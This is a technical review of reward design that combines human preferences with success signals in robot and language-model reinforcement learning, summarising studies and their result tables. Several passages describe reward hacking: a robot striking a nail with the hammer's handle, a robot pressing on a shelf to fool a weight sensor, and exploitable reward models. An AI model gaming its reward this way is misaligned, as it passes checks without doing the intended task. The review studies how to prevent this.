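Some developers want to use preferences only to guide the policy to its first successes. They might try to turn an existing reward model into a potential, but a reward model usually scores actions as well as situations. If the potential Φ(s, a) depends on the action, shaping lowers each action's value by a different amount. According to *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), the policy must therefore add Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a well-known method for converting arbitrary rewards into potentials can still change the best policy, and describes a cruder alternative that shrinks the added reward to zero during training.

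Robotics and game researchers combined human feedback with task rewards well before neural reward models. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, started from a system in which a person watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a task.) The agent learned first from the person and then from the task's own reward. Several ways of combining the two worked better than either alone. The most successful ones changed how the agent chose actions and left the reward unchanged. They either added the predicted human approval to each action's value or sometimes chose the action with the highest predicted approval.

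In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone later let people give feedback while the agent was learning from the task. Their influence grew in situations where they had recently given feedback and faded elsewhere, so the task reward dominated in the long run.

Fading removes the risk of a badly chosen λ, provided the policy trains long enough afterwards to correct what it learned. It also removes the preference between A and B. A robot trained this way may still move smoothly because of its earlier training, but the final reward doesn't stop it from becoming jerky if that saves time.

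### Learning a correction to a known reward

A weighted sum fixes the two rewards separately. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the comparisons to fit the sum itself. They start with a prior reward r₀, such as a designer's best guess, and train a network r′ to correct it:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a))

The preference loss applies to the total r, but training changes only r′. If r₀ already gives success as much weight as people do, the comparisons don't train the network to add more, so this design avoids counting success twice.

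It also handles the file that contains only comparisons between A and D better than the joint loss does. That file requires w_m + w_s to be about 3. If the prior is a success reward of 2 and a small squared penalty keeps the correction small, the remaining 1 is split equally between the two weights, giving w_m = 0.5 and w_s = 2.5. Success then outweighs smoothness, but smoothness still counts. The result depends a good deal on the size of the prior, however. With a prior of 0, both weights are 1.5, and with a prior above 3, the correction must be negative and w_m falls below zero.

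Cao and colleagues justify their design similarly, since a bell-shaped prior distribution around r₀ implies a squared penalty on the correction. In their experiments, they instead kept each step's correction between −1 and 1. Corrections within that limit could still outweigh a sparse success reward, because they could add up to 500 over 500 steps. The paper illustrates the idea with a car that earns 10 for reaching its goal and loses 1 near an obstacle, but none of the main experiments used a prior of that kind.

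They did test distances and a reward learned from demonstrations as priors, on five simulated robot-arm tasks. They added the corrections to PEBBLE, an existing preference-based algorithm. A program used the hidden true reward to generate up to 10,000 comparisons per task. The percentages in the next table are averages over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as well as the final result.

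| Prior reward | Average success during training |
|---|---|
| None (PEBBLE) | 64.4% |
| Object close to its target | 69.9% |
| Gripper close to the object | 76.3% |
| Both distances | 77.8% |
| Learned from 50 demonstrations | 71.2% |
| True reward, no comparisons | 89.0% |

Rewarding the gripper for approaching the object helped almost as much as rewarding both distances together. Cao and colleagues conclude that a prior is most useful when it covers the first stage of a task. An outcome label covers only the last moment, so it would probably speed up learning less, whatever its effect on the final behaviour.

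On a button-pressing task with only 1,000 comparisons, success at the end of training was 59.0% for PEBBLE and 97.3% with both distances as the prior. The improvement was smaller when the program gave wrong answers by reversing one comparison in ten on the same task. Average success was then 18.4% for PEBBLE and 33.4% with both distances.

On a door-unlocking task, policies trained on a prior alone reached at most 60% success, while those trained with the correction reached 100%. On the other four tasks, some of the distance rewards were good enough without any comparisons.

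The researchers then trained policies in simulation for a real Franka arm, again with computed comparisons. After 800,000 training steps, the policy for pushing a cube succeeded in 95% of real attempts with the correction and 90% without it. On a task that involved picking up the cube first, the success rates were 95% and 0%, but PEBBLE had no reward for approaching the cube and may never have found it. The correction also helped in a small test that used 400 human comparisons for opening a window. The people could see each clip's summed reward while they chose, so their answers weren't fully independent of it.

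A simpler way to use the same prior knowledge is to train one network on the prior and then fine-tune it on comparisons. When Cao and colleagues did this with the reward learned from demonstrations, the fine-tuned network led to 20% success at pressing a button, compared with 100% for the same reward with a separate correction. They attribute the gap to the change of loss function between the two stages, which can make the gradients jump. This change doesn't always cause harm, because Muslimani and Taylor also switched from squared error to the preference loss and saw no significant harm in 36 combinations of algorithm and task. Their first stage taught the network a nearly constant low reward, which may be easier for later training to change than a detailed reward learned from demonstrations.

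Cao and colleagues also reversed the sign of the distance prior, so that it rewarded the arm for staying away. Policies could not learn the task from this reward alone, but they reached 100% success once a correction learned from comparisons was added. The correction network receives r₀ as an input, and reversing the sign of a distance loses no information. Within 50,000 steps, the total reward agreed with almost all the comparisons. The paper's abstract lists the reversed prior among those that improve performance, but on door unlocking the policy learned more slowly than with plain PEBBLE.

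### Rewards from code, video and reasons

Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, also add a learned correction to an explicit reward, but no person writes the reward or makes the comparisons. A language model writes the explicit part as code, with four candidates in each of five rounds. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, compares short videos of the task. The comparisons serve two purposes:

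1. The software keeps the piece of code whose reward agrees with the most comparisons.
2. A second reward model learns from the same comparisons, using images. The vision-language model also rates the importance of each frame, and a term in the loss pulls the step rewards towards those ratings.

The policy's reward is the sum of the two parts, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 per step.

Ni and colleagues have a good reason for choosing reward code by comparisons rather than by the trained policy's success rate. When a robot has to hammer in a nail, code that rewards only the nail's movement leads to high completion, but the robot can hit the nail with the hammer's handle. Policies trained on the simulator's sparse reward also did this.

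| Reward | Average success on seven simulated tasks | Hammering | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse success reward | 69.6% | 60.7% | 0% |
| Code only | 83.4% | 54.0% | 88.0% |
| Learned reward only | 59.0% | 49.3% | 36.0% |
| Both (CoRe) | 99.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Hand-written step-by-step reward | 99.3% | 97.3% | 100% |

(The averages in the second and third rows follow from the task results in the paper.)

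The two parts work better together than alone. On button pressing, code alone gave 59.3% and the learned reward alone gave 8.7%, but together they gave 100%. After transfer to a real UR5 arm, CoRe's policy hammered successfully in 80% of attempts, compared with 35% for the best of six rival methods.

But this is only indirect evidence about combining preferences with success. No run added the learned reward to the sparse one, so the experiment does not show whether a success label could have replaced the code. The comparisons also mostly concerned progress. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it favoured the video in which the task was further along. The vision-language model was right 51.5% of the time, wrong 15.0% of the time and undecided otherwise. They also made the robot arm invisible in the images for the learned reward, so that reward could respond to how the hammer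 moved but not to whether the arm moved smoothly.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) tests the weighted sum more directly. A simulated vehicle has to cross rough ground to a goal without hitting obstacles. People made 350 comparisons and ticked reasons for each choice, such as a safe distance from obstacles, a shorter path or smoothness. The network has one output for the reward and another that predicts the reasons, with shared lower layers. The policy trains on the task reward plus λ times the learned reward, with both scaled to a similar range.

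With λ = 0.2, success rose from 67.5% to 77.5%. The preference reward was meant to express taste, but people preferred paths that kept away from obstacles, and success meant reaching the goal without a collision. Because preferences and success agreed, the experiment couldn't show the harm that a large λ can do when they conflict. The task reward gave a large bonus at the goal and penalties for collisions, but it also rewarded progress on the way, so it wasn't a plain outcome label.

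In a second set of runs, Nayak and colleagues varied the reward model's loss. Besides the reasons, they tried penalizing large rewards and sudden changes from one step to the next.

| Reward model trained with | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Annotators' approval, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons and penalty | 75.0% | 81.7% | 81.8% |
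| All three | 78.3% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The last column shows how often three annotators, who didn't know which policy was which, chose the policy's path from a pair. A reward model trained only on comparisons did not improve success and led to paths that people mostly rejected. The penalty helped at least as much as the reasons did, perhaps because it also pulls the average reward towards zero and so fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined. With three annotators and a few dozen test drives per policy, the differences among the last three rows are too small to rank them.

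### Strict priority for success

With all these sums, enough smoothness can make up for a failure. If no amount of smoothness should, the rewards can be given a strict, or lexicographic, priority instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this for any number of rewards. The policy must maximise the first reward, then maximise the second among all policies that maximise the first, and so on. With success first and smoothness second, A ranks above B and both rank above C, however long the task is.

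In a task with finitely many situations and actions, a weighted sum with a small enough λ picks the same policies. But the required λ depends on the gap between the best success rate and the next best, which developers rarely know. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises weighted sums for needing expert knowledge and a lot of tuning. The usual alternative is to train many policies with different weights and pick one, but this takes a lot of compute when there are many objectives.

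Strict priority can also be stricter than anyone wants. Consider a robot that can follow one of three policies:

| Policy | Success rate | Share of smooth steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 96% | 10% |
| Balanced | 95% | 90% |
| Timid | 60% | 100% |

Strict priority selects the hasty policy, giving up nearly all smoothness for one more success in a hundred. If the success rates are estimated from a few hundred attempts, even that gain may be due to chance. The weighted sum selects the hasty policy when λH is below 0.0125, the balanced one between 0.0125 and 3.5, and the timid one above that. Most people would choose the balanced policy, and a wide range of weights selects it here. At λH = 2 a smooth failure scores higher than a jerky success, but this does no harm because the balanced policy is nearly always both smooth and successful. The weighted sum becomes dangerous when no such policy exists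 or training fails to find it.

As a compromise, the developer can require a success rate of, say, 90% and maximise smoothness among the policies that meet this threshold, which again selects the balanced one. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. An algorithm can enforce the threshold by raising the weight on success while the policy is below it and lowering the weight while the policy is above it. The developer then chooses a success rate, which is much easier to discuss than a λ of 0.0001.

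Algorithms for strict priorities have been less reliable than the definition suggests. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier methods were rules of thumb without guarantees and that some never reached the goal. The Bellman equation, which lets ordinary algorithms work out the value of a situation from the value of the next one, doesn't apply to strictly ordered objectives. Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the direction of each training step instead. The general idea of such projections is to take the step that would improve smoothness and remove any part of it that would lower success. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients for success and smoothness, and they conflict, the adjusted step is

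g₂ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₁|²) × g₁

To a first approximation, this step leaves success unchanged, but it requires a good estimate of g₁, which can't be obtained from a policy that never succeeds. Early in training, giving a sparse reward strict priority therefore has no effect, and the policy learns only to be smooth.

Under strict priority, people's preferences also can't outweigh the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the robot can trigger the weight sensor every time by pressing on the shelf, but gets the cup into the cupboard in only 95% of attempts. Pressing on the shelf then ranks higher, no matter how many people object to the videos of it. Under a weighted sum, putting the cup away ranks higher as long as those objections lower the total reward for pressing by more than 0.05. Some developers of language models face the same risk when they count the preference reward only for answers that a verifier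 accepts.

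## Turning a final result into step-by-step rewards

Even when success has strict priority, its label arrives only at the end of an attempt. Potential-based shaping can supply earlier feedback, but someone must choose the potential function. Several methods instead learn step rewards from past attempts and their outcome labels. Many ways of dividing credit among the steps can fit the same labels, and preference comparisons can rule out some of them.

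### Dividing the result among the steps

*Return decomposition* replaces the reward at the end of an attempt with rewards at every step that add up to the same total. The best-known method is RUDDER, short for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". A network reads an attempt from the start and predicts the final result after each step. The reward for a step is the change in the prediction:

r_t = g(first t steps) − g(first t − 1 steps)

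where g is the predicted result, counted as 0 before the first step. The predictions in between cancel, so the step rewards add up to the last prediction, which training pushes towards the true result.

Take a version of the cup task with three steps: grip, carry and release. Half of the grips are firm. A firm grip leads to success 70% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. Here are four ways of dividing a success:

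| Way of dividing | Firm grip | Weak grip | Carry | Cup placed after firm grip | Cup placed after weak grip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at the end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Change in chance of success | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Reversed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

If the robot drops the cup, the last reward is 1 lower. The rewards in every row therefore add up to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so requiring them to add up to the outcome doesn't rule out any row. All four rows also have the same best policy.

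They differ in how fast a robot can learn from them. In the third row, the average reward still to come is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0 after a firm grip, and also 0 after a weak one, so the robot can judge a grip by its immediate reward alone. In the reversed row, a weak grip gets more immediate reward, and the robot has to learn from many releases that it loses the difference later. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists the third row's method among the established approaches, describing it as redistributing reward until the expected future return is zero. The paper also mentions a cruder approach, which smooths the reward over the whole trajectory and so credits the mistakes in a successful attempt as much as the good steps.

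RUDDER is designed to produce the third row, but it needs enough successes to predict the result well. Comparisons of partial attempts can help. Suppose people compare clips that stop just after the grip. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third row gives a 65% chance that they choose the firm grip, the first two rows give 50%, and the reversed row gives 35%. If people usually choose the firm grip, only the third row fits. They will probably choose it far more than 65% of the time, so the model also needs a scale factor. These clips determine only the difference between the two grips. Determining the rest would require comparing clips of different lengths, such as a grip against a grip followed by a carry.

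An ordinary reward model will reward a firm grip as if the success it makes more likely had already happened. This error is harmless when the step rewards must add up to a fixed total, because the reward for the release is then reduced by whatever the grip earned too early. But the fixed total also cancels any reward for smoothness, as with potential-based shaping, so here human comparisons can speed up learning but can't make one way of succeeding earn more than another.

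A reward model's score can also be divided into step-by-step rewards. Chan and colleagues use a language model's reward model, which is trained on comparisons and gives one score to a finished answer. As it computes the score, the network assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) an attention weight, and these weights add up to 1. Each token's reward is its weight times the final score, which takes almost no extra computation to calculate. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training in three tests.

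They also argue that the best policy stays the same, because the token rewards form a potential difference. The token rewards do add up to the right total for every answer, but their weights depend on the whole answer, so a later word can change the reward of an earlier one. An algorithm that credits each word only with the rewards after it might favour words that draw attention away from earlier ones. The token rewards also all have the same sign, because they are shares of one number, so a good step in a bad answer still gets a penalty.

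### Rewarding resemblance to past successes

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, drop the requirement that the step rewards add up to the result. They keep the outcome reward and add a bonus for doing what successful attempts did:

reward = outcome + λ × clip(log(w⁺ / w⁻))

Here w⁺ is how often this action occurred in this situation at the same step of past successes, and w⁻ is how often it did in past failures. Clipping keeps the logarithm between −β and β. In the cup example, 87.5% of successes and 25% of failures begin with a firm grip, so the logarithm for that grip is log 3.5, or 1.25. For a weak grip, it is −1.79.

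A robot with cameras never sees exactly the same situation twice, so counting is useless. The researchers train a classifier instead. It receives a situation and an action and estimates the probability f that they came from a success. If training draws equally on successes and failures, f/(1 − f) approximates w⁺/w⁻. The full algorithm has four steps:

1. An existing policy, if there is one, makes some attempts (20 in most of the experiments), and the software sorts them into successes and failures.
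2. The classifier trains on the two piles.
3. The current policy makes another attempt, which goes on the pile that matches its outcome label.
4. The classifier trains on the enlarged piles, the policy trains on the combined reward, and the process returns to step 3.

The main theorem is that any policy with the highest combined reward also has the highest success rate, for every positive λ and β. It assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, although the starting situation may vary. All attempts last the same number of steps, and a robot that succeeds early waits in a final state.

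To prove this, suppose the robot reaches a situation from which it can no longer succeed in time. No past success can have passed through that situation at the same step, because repeating its actions would succeed again. Every remaining step therefore earns the lowest possible bonus, −λβ. A path that still succeeds earns 1 for the outcome, and none of its bonuses is below −λβ, so over the same number of steps it scores at least 1 more than the failing path.

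The argument fails when results are uncertain. Suppose that throwing the cup works one time in ten and placing it works nine times in ten, but the only recorded throw happened to succeed. Its w⁻ is zero, so throwing earns the maximum bonus. If λβ is 1 and placing earns a bonus of 0.1, throwing is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 on average and placing is worth 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. Failed throws would soon correct the classifier, but the theorem no longer rules out a preference for throwing. A bonus this large is plausible, since Tsao and colleagues clip at 20 and use weights of 0.05 to 0.1, which allows a bonus of 1 to 2 on a single step.

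The results are still good. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, policies trained by imitation started with success rates between 1% and 55%. With the bonus, two training algorithms raised the averages above 80%. On three harder kitchen tasks, the bonus raised success to about 90%, while none of the rival rewards improved it. The bonus also roughly halved the practice that π₀, a large general-purpose robot policy, needed to reach 90% success on four tasks.

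A person supplied the outcome labels for the tests on a real robot arm. The three tasks were putting toy corn in a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. All three policies exceeded a success rate of 80%, measured over 20 attempts at a time. With the outcome label alone, the arm failed to improve on the corn and drawer tasks.

SORS, one of the rivals, ranks whole attempts by their discounted return and fits a reward model to the ranking with the preference loss, similar to the approach with success-failure pairs described earlier. Success visitation matching did consistently better. SORS learns which steps mattered only from whole-attempt totals, whereas the classifier is trained on a label for every step, though that label is often wrong for good steps in failed attempts.

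The failures also mattered, since learning slowed when the researchers mixed successes in with them. On the kitchen tasks, never adding new successes to the original ones also worked less well. But on two easier tasks with 200 human demonstrations, a method that imitated the demonstrations and ignored the outcome labels did equally well.

The bonus doesn't distinguish good ways of succeeding from bad ones, so if most early successes were jerky, it rewards jerky motion. Human preferences could help. A person could move the jerky successes to the other set, and the theorem would still hold, because the proof requires only that the set of successes contain no failures. Moving too many would presumably slow learning, as in the mixing experiment.

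### Step scores from a language model's probabilities

For language models, an *implicit process reward model* can score each step even though it is trained only on whether final answers are correct. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced the approach. PRIME, the method from *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025), uses it during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the scoring model on newly graded answers. Tsao and colleagues summarise this as using the log probabilities of an outcome reward model as a dense reward.

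The scoring model is itself a language model, and it starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. The score of token t is

r_t = β × log [ P_score(token t | text so far) / P_ref(token t | text so far) ]

where β is now just a scale. The scores add up to β times the log ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to the whole answer. Training puts this total into the logistic function and fits it to the verifier's labels, as in the outcome term with its threshold at 0. Nobody labels a single step.

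It is less obvious why the step scores should mean anything. Let R be the total score of a finished answer. Averaging exp(R/β) over all the ways the reference model might complete a partial answer gives exactly the ratio of the two models' probabilities for that partial answer. The running total after t tokens is therefore

β × log (average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's completions)

The running total of the token rewards is a kind of forecast of the final score, and each token's reward is the change in that forecast, as in RUDDER.

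Suppose an answer can begin with either of two lines, which the reference model writes equally often. The model reaches the right result 80% of the time after the first line and 20% of the time after the second. With β = 1, suppose the trained total reward is 0.59 for every right answer and −1.61 for every wrong one. The first line then gets a reward of 0.39 and the second gets −0.65, although the verifier checked only the final results.

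By the same algebra, the average of exp(R/β) before the first token has to be 1, so the average of R over the reference model's answers can never be above 0, even for an easy question that it always answers correctly. The totals can rank answers to the same question, but they are a poor guide to which of two questions the model answered better. Accidental success is also still a problem, because a lucky guess in the training data raises the scores of the reasoning before it.

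The same scores can also be trained on comparisons. Applying the preference loss to the difference between two answers' total scores gives direct preference optimization, a common way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model. People could also compare partial answers, since each has a running total. Their judgments would be direct evidence about the middle of an answer, where outcome labels provide only a forecast of the final result.

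Other methods estimate the chance of success from each partial answer directly, by having the language model finish it many times. Tsao and colleagues point out that robots can't do this, because nobody can put the cup and the arm back exactly where they were halfway through an attempt.

### Stages marked by people

On a very long task, people can mark the stages themselves. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, had annotators record where each subtask begins and ends in videos of T-shirt folding. The software then gives every moment a progress label:

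progress = average share of earlier subtasks + average share of this subtask × fraction of it completed

Suppose gripping takes 20% of an average attempt to move a cup, carrying 50% and placing 30%. Halfway through the carry, progress is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, however long the robot took to grip the cup. Simpler methods measure progress as the share of the attempt's time that has elapsed, which could give a fully flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

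One network predicts the stage and a second predicts the progress within it. The training videos contained no mistakes, so Chen and colleagues rewound parts of them to give the model examples of lost progress. On 36 new robot attempts, the model correctly sorted 35 into successes, partial successes and failures. Without the rewound videos, it sorted 30 correctly and rated failures too highly.

Chen and colleagues then used the predictions to improve imitation. They trained the policy on 200 hours of demonstrations of varying quality, giving more weight to moments followed by a rise in predicted progress.

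| Training of the folding policy | Success from a flat shirt | Success from a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate all demonstrations equally | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Imitate only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weight by an earlier progress model | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weight by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

With twelve trials per cell, only large differences mean much, but the gap between 0 and 8 is large. SARM uses no comparisons, and its progress labels measure typical time, not the chance of success. A firm grip and a weak one both count as a finished grip, so both earn 0.2. Robometer adds comparisons to similar progress labels.

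### Progress estimates and a large success reward

*Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the annotators with models. Its method, VLLR, is for household robots that search for and fetch objects. A language model uses a description of the whole house to break the instruction into subgoals, and a vision-language model estimates progress from the robot's camera images.

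These progress estimates are noisy. In the paper's example, they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, because the model briefly detects the object by mistake. Only progress above the previous maximum earns a reward, so a false peak would earn a large reward and then keep real progress from being rewarded for most of the attempt. The software therefore discards estimates that rise too far above the median of their neighbours.

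Querying the vision-language model at every training step would take too much compute, so Yong and colleagues use it only for the first 200,000 of 20 to 50 million steps. During those steps, they use it to train the value function but not the policy. Wiewiora's result suggests that this can have much the same effect as reward shaping.

The main training then uses

10 × success + 0.1 × self-certainty

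Self-certainty is zero when the policy gives all its actions equal probability and rises as the policy concentrates probability on a few of them. The idea is that a well-trained policy tends to have higher self-certainty when the task is going well. The success reward is meant to stop the policy from concentrating on the wrong actions.

Success has a hundred times the weight of self-certainty, but self-certainty is rewarded at every step. With 20 possible actions and 90% of the probability on one of them, self-certainty is about 2, which adds 0.2 to the reward at each step. Fifty such steps add as much as success does, before discounting. Yong and colleagues report that a larger weight on self-certainty made training collapse.

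| Task | Imitation only | Sparse success reward | VLLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| Find and pick up an object | 14.0% | 65.2% | 70.7% |
| Pick up a visible object | 90.1% | 91.8% | 97.0% |
| Visit every room | 40.5% | 60.9% | 68.3% |
| New task: find by comparison ("the largest apple") | – | 66.3% | 67.4% |
| New task: find by use ("something I can sit on") | – | 79.7% | 90.1% |

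The paper's headline gain of 56 points is on finding and picking up an object, and the sparse reward alone accounts for 51 of those points. The two new tasks were absent from the imitation data, but the policies practised each one for 50 million steps. The results therefore show that the same reward method can work on a new task, but not that a trained policy will succeed there without practice. On the second new task, self-certainty alone reached 89.7% and the initial value estimate alone reached 89.0%, so combining them adds little.

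### How dense a reward should be

A more detailed reward can also teach habits that don't transfer. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models to plan trips by searching for flights, hotels and restaurants. A program checks the finished plan against common-sense rules and the user's requirements, such as a budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

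The researchers compared four rewards. The sparsest gives one point for success. An intermediate one adds a point for passing all the common-sense checks and another for meeting all the requirements. The densest also adds the share of checks passed in each group. The fourth, a curriculum, starts with the densest and ends with the sparsest. All four score the finished plan, so even the densest doesn't reward individual searches.

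| Reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | 7 billion, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 41.9% |
| Success only | 33.8% | 46.6% | 60.9% | 38.7% |
| Intermediate | 30.1% | 48.2% | 58.9% | 42.9% |
| Densest | 33.1% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 36.7% |
| Curriculum | 34.9% | 49.9% | 57.0% | 41.1% |

The first three columns of results give success on 1,000 new travel requests. The last gives average accuracy on seven sets of general-knowledge questions, which the model answers with a Wikipedia search tool.

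The success-only reward was never the best, but it came second at two of the three sizes and was at most 3.3 points behind the best reward. With 1,000 requests, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues' conclusion that feedback on the outcome alone is insufficient for long tasks is therefore too strong.

The loss on other tasks is larger. The densest reward gave the largest model its best travel plans but lowered its accuracy on the knowledge questions by 5.2 points. Wu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the travel task. But density alone doesn't explain the loss, because the success-only reward also lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, and in the smallest model it generalised worse than the densest reward (21.8% against 24.3%). Only the intermediate reward beat imitation on the knowledge questions at all three model sizes.

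The mix of training tasks mattered more than any of these choices. With the curriculum reward, the middle-sized model reached 49.9% after training on requests of mixed difficulty but only 25.9% after training on hard ones, where it rarely succeeded. Including easier tasks is another way to make rewards less sparse.

### Subgoals against learned preferences

*VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares subgoal information with a dense reward learned from preferences. Its robots learn with a critic, a network that estimates the future return of each possible action. VADAR's critic makes a separate estimate for every subgoal. For the cup, the subgoals might be holding it, reaching the cupboard and having the cup inside. The reward for each subgoal is −1 per step until the robot reaches it and a small positive number afterwards. Every recorded step updates the estimates for all the subgoals.

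The policy then maximises a weighted sum of the estimates. The default weighting leaves out the current subgoal and counts all the later ones, so while gripping the cup, the robot chooses the grip that will make the cupboard easiest to reach rather than a quick but awkward one. Once trained, the policy needs no information about subgoals.

As a comparison, Saxena and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences and on additional successful and failed runs. VaDar matched or beat it, with the largest gains on long kitchen tasks, and only VaDar learned to load a dishwasher reliably. Training a separate preference-based reward model for each subgoal and combining them with the same weighting also did significantly worse than VaDar. These results are evidence against using preferences as a substitute for known subgoals, but they are less informative about human taste because the benchmarks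 measure only success.

The advantage seems to come from better estimates, not just more frequent rewards. When the researchers added the subgoal rewards together and trained an ordinary critic on the sum, the robot failed to learn the harder tasks. But when they kept the separate estimates for training and let the policy use only the one for the final goal, the robot still did much better than with a sparse reward. They also froze a policy and let a critic choose among four proposed actions. On a tool-hanging task, success rose from 32% to 77% with VaDar's critic and to 44% with a critic trained on the sparse reward.

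The method still needs a person or a vision-language model to identify when each subgoal is complete. It can also estimate different objectives separately. In a small test, separate estimates for finishing the task and avoiding obstacles gave better and more stable results than one estimate of the combined reward, even with the best weighting. A reward model for smoothness could also have its own estimate.

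## Verifiers and preference models in language model training

Developers of language models have the same two signals as robotics researchers: task success or failure, and human preferences. A verifier can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a program's tests. A reward model trained on human comparisons can score answers that no program can check, such as a letter of condolence. Developers can choose one of the two to score the answers to each prompt, use both on the same answer, or train the reward model on right and wrong answers.

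These designs differ in what happens to the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a user asks how many days lie between two dates, and the reward model scores a well-explained wrong answer above a plain right one:

| Reward | Right, plain | Right, well explained | Wrong, well explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Verifier alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
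| Product | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

If the developer sends the prompt to the reward model, the mistake remains. Sending it to the verifier removes the mistake, but then a good explanation adds nothing to the reward. Adding or multiplying the two scores ranks the answers sensibly. Training the reward model on pairs of right and wrong answers is meant to lower the 0.7 directly.

### One reward for each prompt

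*STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), on a text-and-image model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes sending tasks with a known answer to verifiers and open-ended tasks to a reward model that compares answers in pairs. Some fixed rules also apply to the open-ended tasks. One sets the reward to zero if an answer contains an invented reference or link. This rule is in effect a small verifier for the one part of an open-ended answer that a program can check, and it catches a fault that a reward model could easily miss.

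Routing avoids weighing two scores for the same answer. But both kinds of prompt train the same policy, so training on one kind can undo progress on the other. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), from the South Korean company NAVER, reports that preference training slightly lowered reasoning ability when it came after training with verifiers. NAVER's researchers then ran the two at the same time. Their reward model learned from human preferences and scored only the final response, which left the policy free to reason in any way that led to a good response.

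*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, keeps the stages separate and repairs the damage afterwards. Reasoning tasks come first, with a reward of 0 or 1. A later stage covers general requests and combines fixed rules, outcome reward models and language models that act as judges. The report describes the outcome reward models as steadier but easier to exploit, and the judges as noisier but harder to exploit. In a final stage, the finished models from earlier stages act as teachers, and each token earns

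log [ P_teacher(token | text so far) / P_student(token | text so far) ]

The reward is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the current model does. PRIME's step scores have the same form, but this reward restores skills that a later training stage weakened.

Developers can also limit how far training on a learned reward moves the policy. For general prompts, *StructVRM* (2025) penalizes the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, with a weight of only 0.00001, to discourage reward hacking. It drops the penalty for verifiable prompts so that the policy can explore.

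### What transfers between mathematics and conversation

In a routed system, the prompts and the reward change together, so it is hard to tell which of them produced an improvement. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied them separately. Most of their runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without chat training. Every run used the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts from one or two of three pools:

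- Math: competition problems with known answers.
- Web: questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, also with known answers.
- Chat: open-ended requests on subjects from computing to travel, without reference answers. Only 4.4% concerned mathematics or statistics.

For Math, a rule-based verifier gave 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. For Web, a small language model compared the final answer with the reference and gave 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it found no final answer. The third reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on comparisons that people and AI systems curated together. It scored the whole response without a reference answer.

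Two runs used a verifier for half of the prompts and the reward model for the other half. In both runs, Yin and colleagues divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. Without the division, a gap of a few points between two chat answers would have counted several times as much as the gap between a right and a wrong solution.

The first two columns of results below give the share of problems solved. The last two show how often a language model preferred the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4.

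| Prompts and reward | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Math, verifier | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Math, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Web, verifier | 77.6% | 84.2% | 35.1% | 65.9% |
| Web, reward model | 78.6% | 78.0% | 47.8% | 73.7% |
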